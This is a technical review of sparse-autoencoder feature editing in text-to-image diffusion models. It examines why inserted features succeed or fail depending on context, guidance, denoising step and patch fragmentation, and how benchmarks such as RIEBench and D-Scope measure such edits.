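A single unit often responds to unrelated things. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) call this the polysemanticity problem in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. In an invented example with two units, a door has the activation pattern (0.8, 0.6) and a wheel has (0.8, −0.6), so the first unit is active for both. Switching on only the first unit adds (1, 0), which equals 0.625 of the door pattern plus 0.625 of the wheel pattern. To add only a door, an experimenter has to add the door's whole pattern.

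Surkov and colleagues attribute this to *superposition*. A network can represent more patterns than it has units if the patterns overlap, and it can still tell them apart if only a few are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into coefficients s, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

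$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

TopK keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Each $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is a feature, a fixed direction in activation space, and $s_\rho$ is the amount of it at that location. The b terms are learned constants. Training adjusts the encoder and the features to minimise the squared error $\lVert h - h'\rVert^2$, with an extra term to revive features that have stopped activating. An older version, which Olson and colleagues also test, penalises the sum of the coefficients instead of using TopK.

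The training needs no labels or segmentation, whereas Bau and colleagues needed a segmentation network to find their door units. The features also tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to score how similar pictures were when they strongly activated the same feature in one block of SDXL Turbo. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for pictures that activated the same neuron and 0.57 for random pictures. In the middle block, the difference was smaller, with 0.70 for features and 0.67 for neurons. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, also found features more interpretable than neurons in FLUX.1, a larger model, although a few of its neurons scored extremely well.

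### Adding a feature at chosen locations

Surkov and colleagues switched off each of the 11 transformer blocks in turn and kept the four that affected the picture most, named down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1 after their places in the U-net. For each one, they trained an autoencoder on the update that the block adds to its input. They used 1.5 million prompts, each of which gave a 16 by 16 grid of locations with 1,280 activations per location, for a total of 384 million training examples per block. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 features, four times the number of activations at a location.

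To switch on feature ρ, a user paints a mask M over part of the grid. If $u_p$ is the block's update at location p, the edited update is

$$u'_p = u_p + \alpha M_p\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

where $M_p$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and α sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each location corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as in layer 4 of the church generator.

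This edit adds to the existing activations, whereas a GAN insertion overwrites them. The change is therefore the same size at every location under the mask, and what was already there is kept. If a feature takes effect at one masked location but not at another, the difference must come from the context.

Surkov and colleagues add the feature to the original update because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. With ten active features per location, the reconstruction accounted for 74% of the variance in down.2.1 but only 59% in mid.0. Replacing the update with a reconstruction would change the picture slightly even without an edit.

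### Features that need a suitable scene

The four blocks behave quite differently. The table gives Surkov and colleagues' impressions from example pictures, so all of its entries are qualitative.

| Block | Effect on an existing picture | Effect with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Adds, removes or changes whole elements of the scene | Often creates elements related to the feature |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | Not shown |
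| up.0.0 | Adds or changes local details where the context is relevant | Abstract pictures, hard to relate to the feature |
| up.0.1 | Changes texture, colour and lighting locally | Pictures that look like textures |

The features of up.0.0 most resemble the door units. Surkov and colleagues think these features often need relevant features in earlier and later blocks to influence the picture, which would be a case of missing support. For example, they applied feature 1941, which they describe as an ear feature, to the ears of a pirate and a cat, where ears already belonged. They do not report how often it fails elsewhere, such as on a wall, so their claim about relevant context is based on their experience of using the features rather than on a count.

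Changing a feature doesn't always have the expected effect, even in a suitable scene. For the prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, Surkov and colleagues strengthened and weakened the nine most active up.0.0 features. All nine were already active in that picture, so the context was about as favourable as it could be. Six had the expected effect, including features for collars, buttons and party decorations, but three did not, including one for pavilions.

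The empty-prompt test removes much of the context on purpose. It discards the block's whole update and puts a single feature in its place:

$$\text{output}_p = \text{input}_p + \gamma K \mu_\rho\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average activation when it is active, and γ adjusts the strength. Multiplying by K, the usual number of active features, makes up for the missing ones. Under these conditions, a down.2.1 feature can often produce a recognisable element, while an up.0.0 feature produces something abstract.

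That contrast fits the idea that up.0.0 features need other features to be active too, but the test can't identify which ones, because it removes the other features in the same block and the empty prompt also changes what the other blocks do. The model also still draws a scene when the prompt is empty. With the random seed that Surkov and colleagues used, it drew something like a nature painting in greens and browns, and the unedited blocks kept contributing to it. An up.0.0 feature for a shirt collar may fail there because it has no shirt to modify, or because the foliage suppresses it.

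To find features that work together, an experimenter could add an up.0.0 feature alone, a related down.2.1 feature alone, both together, and neither. The method in *DifFRACT* (2026) could help choose the pairs. It traces how features in FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, contribute to features in later layers, then tests the suspected links by scaling a feature up or down during generation. In the paper's case studies, what is named as one feature is often a group of two to six that activate together. If up.0.0 features work in similar groups, adding one at a time would understate what they can do. Scaling has no effect where a feature is inactive, so it could test whether removing a related feature makes an object disappear, but not whether adding one makes an object appear.

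### Which of these findings have numbers behind them

Surkov and colleagues measured the effect of down.2.1 features on an empty prompt. They had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, caption each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then used CLIP to compare the caption with the picture that the feature produced. The average similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the pictures that most activated the feature, 0.25 for pictures generated directly from the caption, and 0.12 for random pictures. The features therefore produce much of what their captions describe with little help from the prompt. The other blocks have no such figures because GPT-4o's captions for their subtler features were unsatisfactory.

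A measurement also supports the link between up.0.1 and texture. Empty-prompt pictures from this block scored 0.20 for similarity to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures and 0.13 for random pictures. Pictures from up.0.0 also scored 0.18, so this measure does not distinguish well between abstract shapes and textures.

To test how far effects spread, Surkov and colleagues scaled features where they were already active and measured the colour change in each part of the picture. At the strongest reduction, up.0.1 features changed pixels by an average of 125.0 inside the active area and 26.8 outside it, on a scale up to 765. For down.2.1 features, the averages were 148.2 inside and 116.0 outside. These figures follow the paper's text; the caption of its table reverses inside and outside, apparently by mistake. The edit itself was zero outside the active area,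 so all of the change there came from later computation. A down.2.1 feature thus alters nearly the whole picture, which may be why it can produce an object with so little support. It can rearrange the surroundings to fit the object, as a latent edit in a GAN does.

### A prompt that suits the feature

Shabalin and colleagues found a clearer case of a feature that needs the right context. They added features to layer 18 of FLUX.1, which uses a transformer instead of a U-net. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". More generally, they found that the prompt had to be related to the feature. They suggest that a later layer's features have little effect unless they relate to the picture the earlier layers have already built up.

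This closely parallels the missing door, except that the relevant context is the prompt instead of the wall. The evidence is thin, though, because Shabalin and colleagues describe one feature and two prompts and do not give a failure rate. They also varied the context of the whole picture, not of one location in it.

Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of the same model and describe good results with several features. They added each feature to the output of layer 18 and every layer after it, whereas Shabalin and colleagues added theirs only at the layer where they trained their autoencoder. Repeating the edit may stop later layers from diluting the signal, much as editing two successive layers worked better than editing one in some GANs. The two groups used different features and prompts, so this explanation is only a guess. Adding the anime feature at every later layer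 as well, with the prompt "A person", would test it directly.

Olson and colleagues edit features in the text encoder instead of the image layers. The encoder turns the prompt into word vectors, so these edits, like TIME's weight edits, change every location at once and can't be confined to a patch of sky.

### Guidance can hide a feature

Most diffusion models run the denoising network twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. *Classifier-free guidance* then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give the formula as

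$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

where ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength, 7.5 in their experiments. SDXL Turbo does not use guidance by default, but SDXL does. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both passes in SDXL, no tiger texture appeared, even at double strength.

The formula explains most of this. Suppose that adding the feature shifts a pass's prediction by δ. A shift that is the same in both passes drops out of the bracket, so guidance doesn't amplify it:

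| Where the experimenter adds the feature | Shift in the guided prediction | With w = 7.5 | Result for the tiger texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passes | δ | δ | Not visible, even at double strength |
| The pass with the prompt | wδ | 7.5δ | Visible |
| The pass with the prompt, and subtracted from the other | (2w − 1)δ | 14δ | Visible, and the best of the three |

Surkov and colleagues describe the two effects as inhibiting each other. By this calculation they cancel only partly, but doubling the strength still gives only 2δ, far below 7.5δ. The real shifts will differ somewhat between the passes because the prompt is part of the context. A researcher unaware of the partial cancellation could easily conclude that the model will not draw tiger stripes on a given object, when the problem is how the edit was applied.

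### The same edit at different steps

Surkov and colleagues also limited edits to parts of a 25-step SDXL run. Edits over the whole run changed the picture most, and edits that began later left more of the original intact. Since a later start also means fewer edited steps, they tried five-step windows too. Features of up.0.1 began to take effect in later windows than features of down.2.1. These findings are again judgements from example pictures.

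*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) measured the effect of timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a door, to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them everywhere else. A segmentation network then located the object, and an edit counted as a success if the object's centre fell in the chosen quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

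| When they edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Style moved toward the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Late | 23% | 78% |

The last column comes from a separate test of adding features for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene across the whole picture. Any increase in similarity to the target, however small, counted as a success, so these percentages are generous. The late edits left the picture almost unchanged, and the early ones changed its composition without giving it the style.

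In the placement test, Tinaz and colleagues used an edit strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, so weaker edits could explain some of the drop after the early stage. They can't fully explain it, because the middle-stage edits visibly distorted the pictures without moving the objects. In one picture, adding the "book" features to the top left turned a teacup there into a book but didn't move the large book. In the church generator, too, a door could replace a window. Once the layout has settled, a feature seems to work best where there is already an object it can replace.

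Tinaz and colleagues report the 80% success rate only as an average over all ten objects, so it does not show that Stable Diffusion will put a door in the sky. Also, the upper part of the picture is not yet sky early in denoising, so the model can put a wall there along with the door. But the layout forms quickly. Tinaz and colleagues could predict where objects would end up from the features at the first step, with an intersection over union of about 0.26, even though the model's own estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable at that step. To test whether a door can be forced into existing sky, an experimenter would have to wait for the sky to form, and by then it may be too late to add any object. A failed late insertion would therefore need a control, such as adding the same door feature to a wall at the same step.

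Even the early edits had to be very strong. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that skip connections and the pass with the empty prompt let information bypass the edit. The empty-prompt pass is a less likely cause, at least within a single step, because leaving it unedited amplifies the change under the guidance formula. Skip connections seem a more likely cause, because they go around the middle of the U-net, where Tinaz and colleagues made their edits.

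The prompt's influence also changes from step to step. *SHIFT* (2026) cites an analysis of FLUX.1 schnell that estimated how much of the computation at each step traces back to text features. The share fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. An edit that needs a suitable prompt may therefore need it mainly at the start.

### One feature, many effects

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step, so feature 100 at one step has no connection with feature 100 at the next. Others have tried to keep the features constant across steps. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one autoencoder on activations from all steps, and *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to diffusion transformers with an autoencoder that takes account of the step. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) shares features most widely, using a single set of 10,240 for all 50 steps of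 SDXL and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied.

A constant feature still doesn't have a constant effect. Lei and Yao show that adding a small amount z of feature j at block b and step t changes the predicted noise by approximately

$$\Delta\epsilon \approx z\,\sigma_b\,J_{b,t,c}\,D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the feature's direction and $\sigma_b$ is the typical scale of the block's updates. The matrix $J_{b,t,c}$ describes how the output of the rest of the network responds to small changes in the block's activations. Because the network is nonlinear, J depends on the step, the prompt c and all the other activations. The change then passes through the remaining steps:

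$$\Delta y_{\text{final}} \approx \sum_{k} F'_{N-1}\cdots F'_{k+1}\,U_k$$

Here $U_k$ is the change that the edit makes at step k, N is the number of steps, and each F′ describes how a later step responds to a change in its input. An edit at the last step passes through no further steps, but an early edit passes through nearly all of them and may grow or fade, depending on the picture.

Both formulas hold only for small changes, and forcing a feature on is usually a large change. They also apply to almost any smooth network, so they show that context can matter, but not which contexts prevent a door from appearing.

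Lei and Yao also found that activity related to an object shifted from down.2.1 toward mid.0 and up.0.1 as denoising went on, although down.2.1 usually kept the largest share. This agrees with the order in which Surkov and colleagues saw the blocks take effect. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse, the model sometimes drew another subject, such as a person, in much the same shape and position. They attribute this to the coarse layout, which forms early and tends to persist. A similar cause may explain why windows turned into paintings in Bau and colleagues' ablations.

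Yeung and colleagues built an autoencoder that shows at which step each feature enters the image. Activations at neighbouring steps are so similar that an autoencoder trained on a whole run uses much of its capacity to represent information carried over from earlier steps. The researchers therefore used a linear formula to predict each sampled step's activations from those of the previous sampled step, then trained the autoencoder on the first step's activations and the prediction errors. With this method, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4% without it.

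To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the right point in 60% of 1,160 runs, compared with 25% both by chance and with an autoencoder trained on the raw activations. If a door feature had a profile like this, it would suggest the step at which to force the feature on. They leave the causal role of individual features open, so an experimenter would still have to add the feature at that step and at others, on walls and in the sky, and compare the results.

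## How well feature edits hold across many scenes

Example pictures show that a feature edit can work, but not how often. Two benchmarks measure this over hundreds of cases, and in both, the edits move the picture toward the intended result on average. But the benchmarks mostly apply each edit where it already suits the scene, so they reveal less about failures like the missing door.

### Moving features between two pictures

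Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that transfers features from one picture to another while SDXL Turbo generates them. The model runs twice from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny in one and a pig in the other. A segmentation model outlines both animals, and the researchers then rank every feature ρ by

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

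where s is the feature's average coefficient inside the outline. They generate the bunny picture again, adding the highest-ranked features and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones. The prompt still asks for a bunny, so anything pig-like in the result comes from the transferred features.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. CLIP measures how well the result matches the other prompt, and LPIPS measures how much it differs from the original picture. Surkov and colleagues vary the strength and the number of features to measure how much of the intended change each method achieves for a given amount of total change.

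Researchers compared features with individual neurons and with a simple form of steering, which transfers the blocks' whole updates instead of selected features. Features gave the best trade-off in every category except deleting an object. Steering was also highly effective. As expected, transferring more and more features at normal strength gave nearly the same result as steering, because enough features together rebuild most of the update. Features have the advantage that an experimenter can transfer only a few of them.

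Edits meant to delete an object often just moved it to another part of the picture. Surkov and colleagues illustrate this failure but do not count how often it occurs. It probably happens because the edit subtracts the object's features only inside its original outline, while the prompt still includes the object, so the model can draw it elsewhere. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in the church generator by ablating tree units over the whole picture. A test limited to the area inside the outline would count a moved object as a successful deletion.

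The RIEBench results also come from favourable cases. In every category, as in the tests of adding an object, Surkov and colleagues discarded examples with missing content or faulty outlines. They kept 296 of 450 examples, from 20 for pose to 47 for style. Some filtering was necessary, because an edit can't transfer an object, such as a pig, from a picture that doesn't contain it. But the filtering also removed requests that the model handles badly, which may include many unusual combinations.

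Pairing the prompts also helps. To add an object, the researchers insert its features where it appeared in the other picture, which started from the same noise, so the model has already drawn the object in that place. For the church, this would be like copying a door from a second version of the same church that has a door at that spot. Surkov and colleagues suggest that the paired prompts supply the context that up.0.0 features seem to need, which may be why the ranking selected that block most often for edits to objects. Inserting the same features with the outline shifted to an unsuitable place would test this.

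### One hundred changes in ten contexts each

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the context. Their benchmark has 100 target changes, such as making a dress red or an umbrella open, with ten prompts for each. Five of the prompts don't specify the attribute, and five state a conflicting one. When the target is a rose in full bloom, for example, one prompt describes a rose in a garden, and its counterpart describes a closed rose bud in the same garden.

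To choose a feature for each change, Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches that activated each feature most strongly, taking at most one per picture. They averaged the patches' representations in SigLIP 2, a network that compares pictures with text, and picked the feature whose average best matched the request. Matching "red dress" directly can return a feature for dresses, so they also tried a contrastive version that subtracts the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress".

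A segmentation model then outlines the object in the unedited picture. The outline serves as the mask for an edit like the one in SDXL Turbo, but with the strength scaled to the activations at each step:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation vector at location p and denoising step t, $M_p$ is the mask, and $\hat u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. R(t) is the typical size of an activation vector at step t, measured on 200 unedited pictures. A strength ρ of 0.3 therefore adds a change 30% as large as a typical activation vector.

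The *regional gain* measures whether the object has moved toward the request:

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = S(C_M(I), q) - S(C_M(I^{(0)}), q)$$

where I is the edited picture, $I^{(0)}$ the original, $C_M$ a crop around the object, q the request, and S the similarity according to SigLIP 2. For change elsewhere, Xu and colleagues average LPIPS over the part of the picture outside the outline, leaving out a margin of 12 pixels.

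Xu and colleagues compared single features with a dense direction, which is the average difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from a prompt that asks for the change. The dense direction has an advantage because computing it requires a picture of the desired result. They tested 15 autoencoders on each of SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt and SANA. The first two generate a picture in one step, and SANA is the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. The table gives regional gains multiplied by 1,000.

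| Generator | Dense direction | Single feature, best autoencoder | Share of dense gain, best | Share of dense gain, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 69% |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 82% |

These figures use contrastive matching, which beat direct matching for every autoencoder on all three generators. On the two SANA models, it helped most when the prompt stated a conflicting attribute. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change, while shapes and states, such as an open umbrella, were harder. Xu and colleagues plot averages for each category and type of prompt, so the results do not show how many contexts failed.

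Some failures may also come from the autoencoder rather than the context. A feature was eligible only if it had been active in at least 64 of 10,000 pictures, and the number of eligible features ranged from 373 to 18,298 out of 18,432, depending on the autoencoder. The three autoencoders with the fewest eligible features gave the weakest edits. With so few to choose from, there may be no good match for a request.

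Even the conflicting prompts test context only mildly. A word in the prompt conflicts with the edit, but the object being edited can always have the requested attribute, since any dress can be red. Adding a door to the sky would be a stronger test, because there is no wall to hold it.

### What choosing the best strength can hide

For every case and random seed, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 and kept the one with the highest regional gain. They then averaged these best results. An invented example with three contexts and three strengths shows what this does:

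| Context | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 10 | −10 | 30 |
| C | 0 | −10 | −30 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 16.7 | −3.3 | 26.7 |

The average of the best results is 26.7, but no single strength averages more than 16.7, so a user who has to set a strength before seeing the result would do worse than the 26.7 suggests. That average also doesn't show that the edit never works in context C.

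Picking the best of several attempts also raises the scores of edits that do nothing useful. If ten attempts changed the score by independent random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest would average about 1.54σ. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures, but the steering benchmark doesn't include the random directions needed to measure it. The comparison with the dense direction is less affected, because Xu and colleagues chose that direction's strength the same way. If selection added 5 points to both SANA-Sprint gains, the true share would be 84% instead of 86%.

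SigLIP 2 is used to choose the feature, set its strength and score the result, so a feature could score well because of a quirk in that network. Scoring the results with a different network would address this, and testing the strength on contexts that weren't used to set it would show whether it generalizes.

A separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, on removing artistic styles, does report results case by case. They picked one feature for each of ten styles and reversed its sign wherever it was strongly active, in pictures of eight kinds of subject. A classifier judged whether each style was still recognisable. The table shows how often it no longer recognised the style, for half of the styles and for the average of all ten:

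| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| All ten styles | 53.8% | 44.0% |

Using the feature for a different style removed the target style from only 3.5% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 1.2% on Nitro-1-PixArt, so the effect depends on which feature is used. But the average isn't typical of any SANA-Sprint style. Six styles disappeared from at least 67.5% of pictures, and the other four from no more than 12.5%. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the best autoencoder for each generator using the same pictures. Some pictures counted as successes still showed brushwork or mosaic patterns.

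### Change outside the edited region

Edits that affected the object more did not reliably change the rest of the picture less. Contrastive matching raised the regional gain for all 15 autoencoders on every generator. It reduced the change outside the object for 14 of them on Nitro-1-PixArt and eight on SANA-Sprint, but for none on SANA. On SANA-Sprint, single features achieved less of the intended change than the dense direction and disturbed the rest of the picture more. Their LPIPS outside the object ranged from 0.153 to 0.176, compared with 0.147 for the dense direction. On Nitro-1-PixArt, single features disturbed the rest of the picture less than the dense direction did.

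Making an edit too strong can increase leakage without any benefit. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the object but did not increase the regional gain.

Xu and colleagues suggest that leakage occurs because they select features by what activates them, while an edit's effect depends on what the feature's direction writes back into the network. In a hypothetical example, a feature might be active on red cloth while later layers treat its direction partly as a signal for warm light, so adding it to a dress would also tint the room. They consider this explanation plausible but do not test it. One test would be to select features by their measured effect on a few trial pictures and see whether leakage falls.

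Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, provide some support for the distinction. They edited features in image-recognition networks and used a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into pictures. Editing two features that were active in nearly the same places could change different things, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was.

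Researchers tested how much the edited pictures reveal by asking a vision-language model which of two new images would activate a feature more. On bird photographs, with one of the networks, the model was right 73.0% of the time after seeing images with high and low activation, and 74.8% after also seeing the edits. On a broader set of photographs, accuracy fell slightly with the edits, from 76.9% to 76.2%. A feature's effect on an image therefore can't be fully predicted from where the feature is active, but the edited pictures added only a little information in this test.

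Some change outside the edited region may be appropriate. When Bau and colleagues added windows to a kitchen, reflections appeared on the tables, and LPIPS would count these as unwanted change. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) studied this question by asking each of five systems that edit pictures on instruction to replace the text inside a marked box in 200 images. Between 3.49% and 11.46% of the pixels outside the box changed noticeably, depending on the system. In one case, a request to change the name on a shop sign also changed the shop's name on a distant menu.

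Li and Chu found less change farther from the box, but the share of changed regions related to the edit stayed between 40% and 58% at all distances. They take this as evidence that the systems understand how parts of a scene belong together. However, they count a region as related if its CLIP similarity to the edited text is above 0.80, which is roughly the median for pairs of text regions. About half of the regions would pass even if the changes had nothing to do with meaning, which weakens this evidence. The menu is a more convincing example, since random leakage would be unlikely to produce the new shop name.

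### Concepts split across patches

A single feature may also cover only part of the object it seems to represent. Autoencoders like those in both benchmarks encode each location separately, and their training loss is a sum over locations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the locations leaves this sum unchanged. Suppose a door covers four locations. Using one feature at all four gives the same loss as using a different feature at each, provided both options reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't directly favor a feature that covers the whole door.

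Mencattini and colleagues designed an autoencoder that divides each location's coefficients into a part shared with its neighbours and a part for local detail. They compared it with standard autoencoders on DINOv2, an image-recognition network. For each class of object, they measured how well the best feature matched the labelled areas, as a percentage of what a trained linear probe achieved. For TopK autoencoders, the new design raised this figure from 57.5% to 65.4%. The new autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately, mainly in fine detail.

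They did not test an image generator, but if its features are fragmented in the same way, switching on a "door" feature at one location might supply only a door panel. On a wall, the surrounding activations could help later layers complete the door, but in the sky nothing would complete it. The feature's effect would then depend strongly on context, partly because the feature represents only part of a door. A larger mask would not solve this, since it would repeat the same piece at every location.

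A better test would be to copy the full set of features from a real door, keeping each at its own position within the door. RIEBench already transfers features this way, but to a place where the model has drawn the object before. If the full set produced a door in the sky and the single feature did not, fragmentation would explain at least part of the failure.

### Edits that depend on the starting point

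Adding a feature moves the activations in the same direction in every scene, which may not be what the change requires. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave FLUX.1 prompts for five ordered levels of an attribute, such as hair from straight to coily, and kept the starting noise the same. The activations for the middle levels did not lie on the straight line between the two ends. They therefore replaced the fixed direction with a shift that depends on the current activations x:

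$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \gamma\big(e(x) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

γ is a curve through the levels, e(x) estimates how far along the curve picture x already is, and α sets how far to move. If the curve is a straight line with direction w, the shift is αw for every picture, as in an ordinary feature edit. On the one-step version of FLUX.1, the curved path raised a CLIP-based measure of change in the intended direction from 0.108 to 0.170 and reduced FID from 47.9 to 28.6, which means the pictures were closer to the reference images.

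This could be one reason shapes and states were hard to change in D-Scope, since a closed bud and a half-open rose may need different shifts to reach full bloom. But the two studies used different models, and Butt and colleagues varied the starting level of an attribute rather than the surrounding scene.

Another approach is to look for a direction that many contexts share. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. One pair might describe a man on a beach and a happy man on a beach, and another a man eating cake and a happy man eating cake. The method computes a direction from each pair and keeps the main component they share, which should remove whatever is specific to beaches or cake. It then adds this component to a word in the prompt, so it can target a particular person but doesn't control where in the picture the change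 occurs.

It would also help to know in advance which features are unreliable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to do this for language models by predicting how stable a feature's effect will be and how far it will spread. The predictions use statistics such as how often the feature is active and which others are active with it.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares scenes directly, though in models that describe pictures instead of drawing them. It reports injecting a concept while a model processed a natural scene without the concept, a plain white image, or random noise. The injection worked much better in natural scenes. With white images, it strongly raised the model's internal score for the concept, but this did not lead to the concept appearing in the model's output.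 With noise, the score rose less, yet the concept appeared in the output more often than with white images. The paper suggests that the model misidentifies some of the noise as the object.

The poor result on a white image looks more like missing support than suppression, because the image contains no sky or trees that could suppress the concept. The paper instead attributes the result to a conflict between the concept and the empty background, which would be closer to suppression. The same design would suit a door feature in an image generator, because a blank background removes both the wall and sky signals, and missing support and suppression predict different results in that case.
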